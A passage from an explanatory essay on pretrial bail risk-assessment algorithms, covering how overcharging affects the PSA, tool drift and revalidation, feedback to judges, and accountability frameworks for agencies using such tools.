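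Unsupported charges triggered the automatic exclusion for 24.5 per cent of Black defendants and 18.1 per cent of others. But these charges made the final recommendation harsher about equally often in both groups, because more Black defendants already had recommendations at or near the harshest level. If a county made its grid more lenient, unsupported charges could start to make recommendations harsher more often for Black defendants than for others.

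This is another argument for giving judges scores instead of recommendations. The PSA's scores for missed court dates and new arrests do not use the current charge, so an officer cannot raise them by overcharging. The violence flag does use the current charge, and about 20 per cent of the San Francisco defendants had the flag at booking. More than half of them would have lost it if staff had used only the conviction charges. Under the Dane County rule, an officer's choice of charge could therefore determine whether the judge saw the PSA. The New York algorithm also uses the current charge, so a judge assistance system built on it could have a similar weakness.

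Lum and colleagues suggest bringing in someone earlier to speak for the defendant, although the police often have not written their report by then. They also suggest tracking how often officers choose the more serious of two similar charges, and holding officers accountable if they systematically overcharge. More simply, a court could also recalculate the advice once the prosecutor has settled on the charges, and promptly review any detention that the new advice no longer supports.

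### Tools that go out of date

A tool can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Morin-Martel gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many algorithms had problems because people's behaviour changed so much. Smaller changes matter too. Suppose 40 per cent of a group of defendants used to miss court, and text-message reminders reduce this to 30 per cent. The tool might still rank people just as well, so its AUC would not fall. But it would still predict a 40 per cent risk for this group, so a system that warns about any release above 35 per cent would warn about releases whose actual risk is now below that threshold.

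Changes in the law can have a similar effect. If police start giving citations for minor offences instead of making arrests, the people who reach a bail hearing will differ from those the developers studied. A new bail law can also change whom judges release, and so whose behaviour the court can observe.

California requires counties to validate their pretrial tools every three years, according to *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021). That is better than no validation, and HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, a critical article from a group of human rights statisticians, reports that jurisdictions rarely validate tools locally. But a tool could still be wrong for most of three years before anyone noticed. The Council on Criminal Justice's framework recommends fully reassessing high-stakes systems every year, and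 immediately after a major update or a drop in performance.

Warnings can make a tool harder to update. If judges follow them and detain more high-risk people, the court will have fewer outcomes to use in estimating the risk of similar people in future. Continuing to withhold a small share of warnings at random would help, because judges would still release some of those defendants.

### Feedback to judges

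A court could give judges less one-sided feedback by telling them how defendants similar to those they detained behaved when other judges released them. A judge who learned that 95 per cent of these defendants came to court and stayed out of trouble might reconsider more readily than one who got another warning.

Grading individual judges is much harder. The 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic study each heard about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16 per cent, chance alone would typically move a judge's rate up or down by about 1.6 percentage points, and the average gap between the judges and the algorithm was only 2.4 points. A court could easily praise or criticise a judge for what was mostly luck, unless it combined several years of cases.

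The feedback should probably be private at first. If a court published only each judge's failed releases, it would increase the pressure to detain people.

### Who answers for the tool

Judges can take responsibility for their bail decisions, but they have no way to check whether a tool still works. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that each agency name officials who are publicly accountable for the system. Its framework classifies anything that influences pretrial release as a "substantial" risk. Before an agency uses such a tool, the head of the agency should approve it in writing, and experts with no ties to the agency or the vendor should test it. The contract should include enforceable performance standards and a right to terminate. Defendants should be able to find out how the tool affected their case and challenge the decision.

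The framework also recommends that agencies generally avoid systems with substantial risk and little proven benefit. Judging by the Dane County results, the PSA would have trouble passing this test as a way to reduce mistakes. The judge assistance system would too, because there is good evidence that an algorithm can predict well but no good evidence that judges would use its warnings well. A court that followed the framework strictly might never run the pilot that could supply the missing evidence. It would make sense to allow a small randomised trial as research, with no commitment to adopt the system.

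Under the framework, agencies should run a pilot, compare it with existing practice and track error rates. For bail, a simple before-and-after comparison would not be good enough. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (September 2026) applies the framework to police reports, public defenders' work and prison classification, but not to bail.

Many courts could not do this checking themselves. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) warns that thousands of police departments, prosecutors' offices, courts and probation units lack the expertise to evaluate AI tools rigorously, while vendors market directly to them. The Council on Criminal Justice raises the possibility of shared review bodies run by states, regions or professional associations. Shared review seems close to essential for bail tools, since a small county lacks the statisticians and has too few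 cases to detect a modest effect.

Naming an accountable official will achieve little unless that person can switch the tool off. Before testing the tool, a court should decide which results would end the test, such as a rise in needless detentions with no fall in new arrests. Otherwise, the officials who bought the tool will decide whether its results are good enough.
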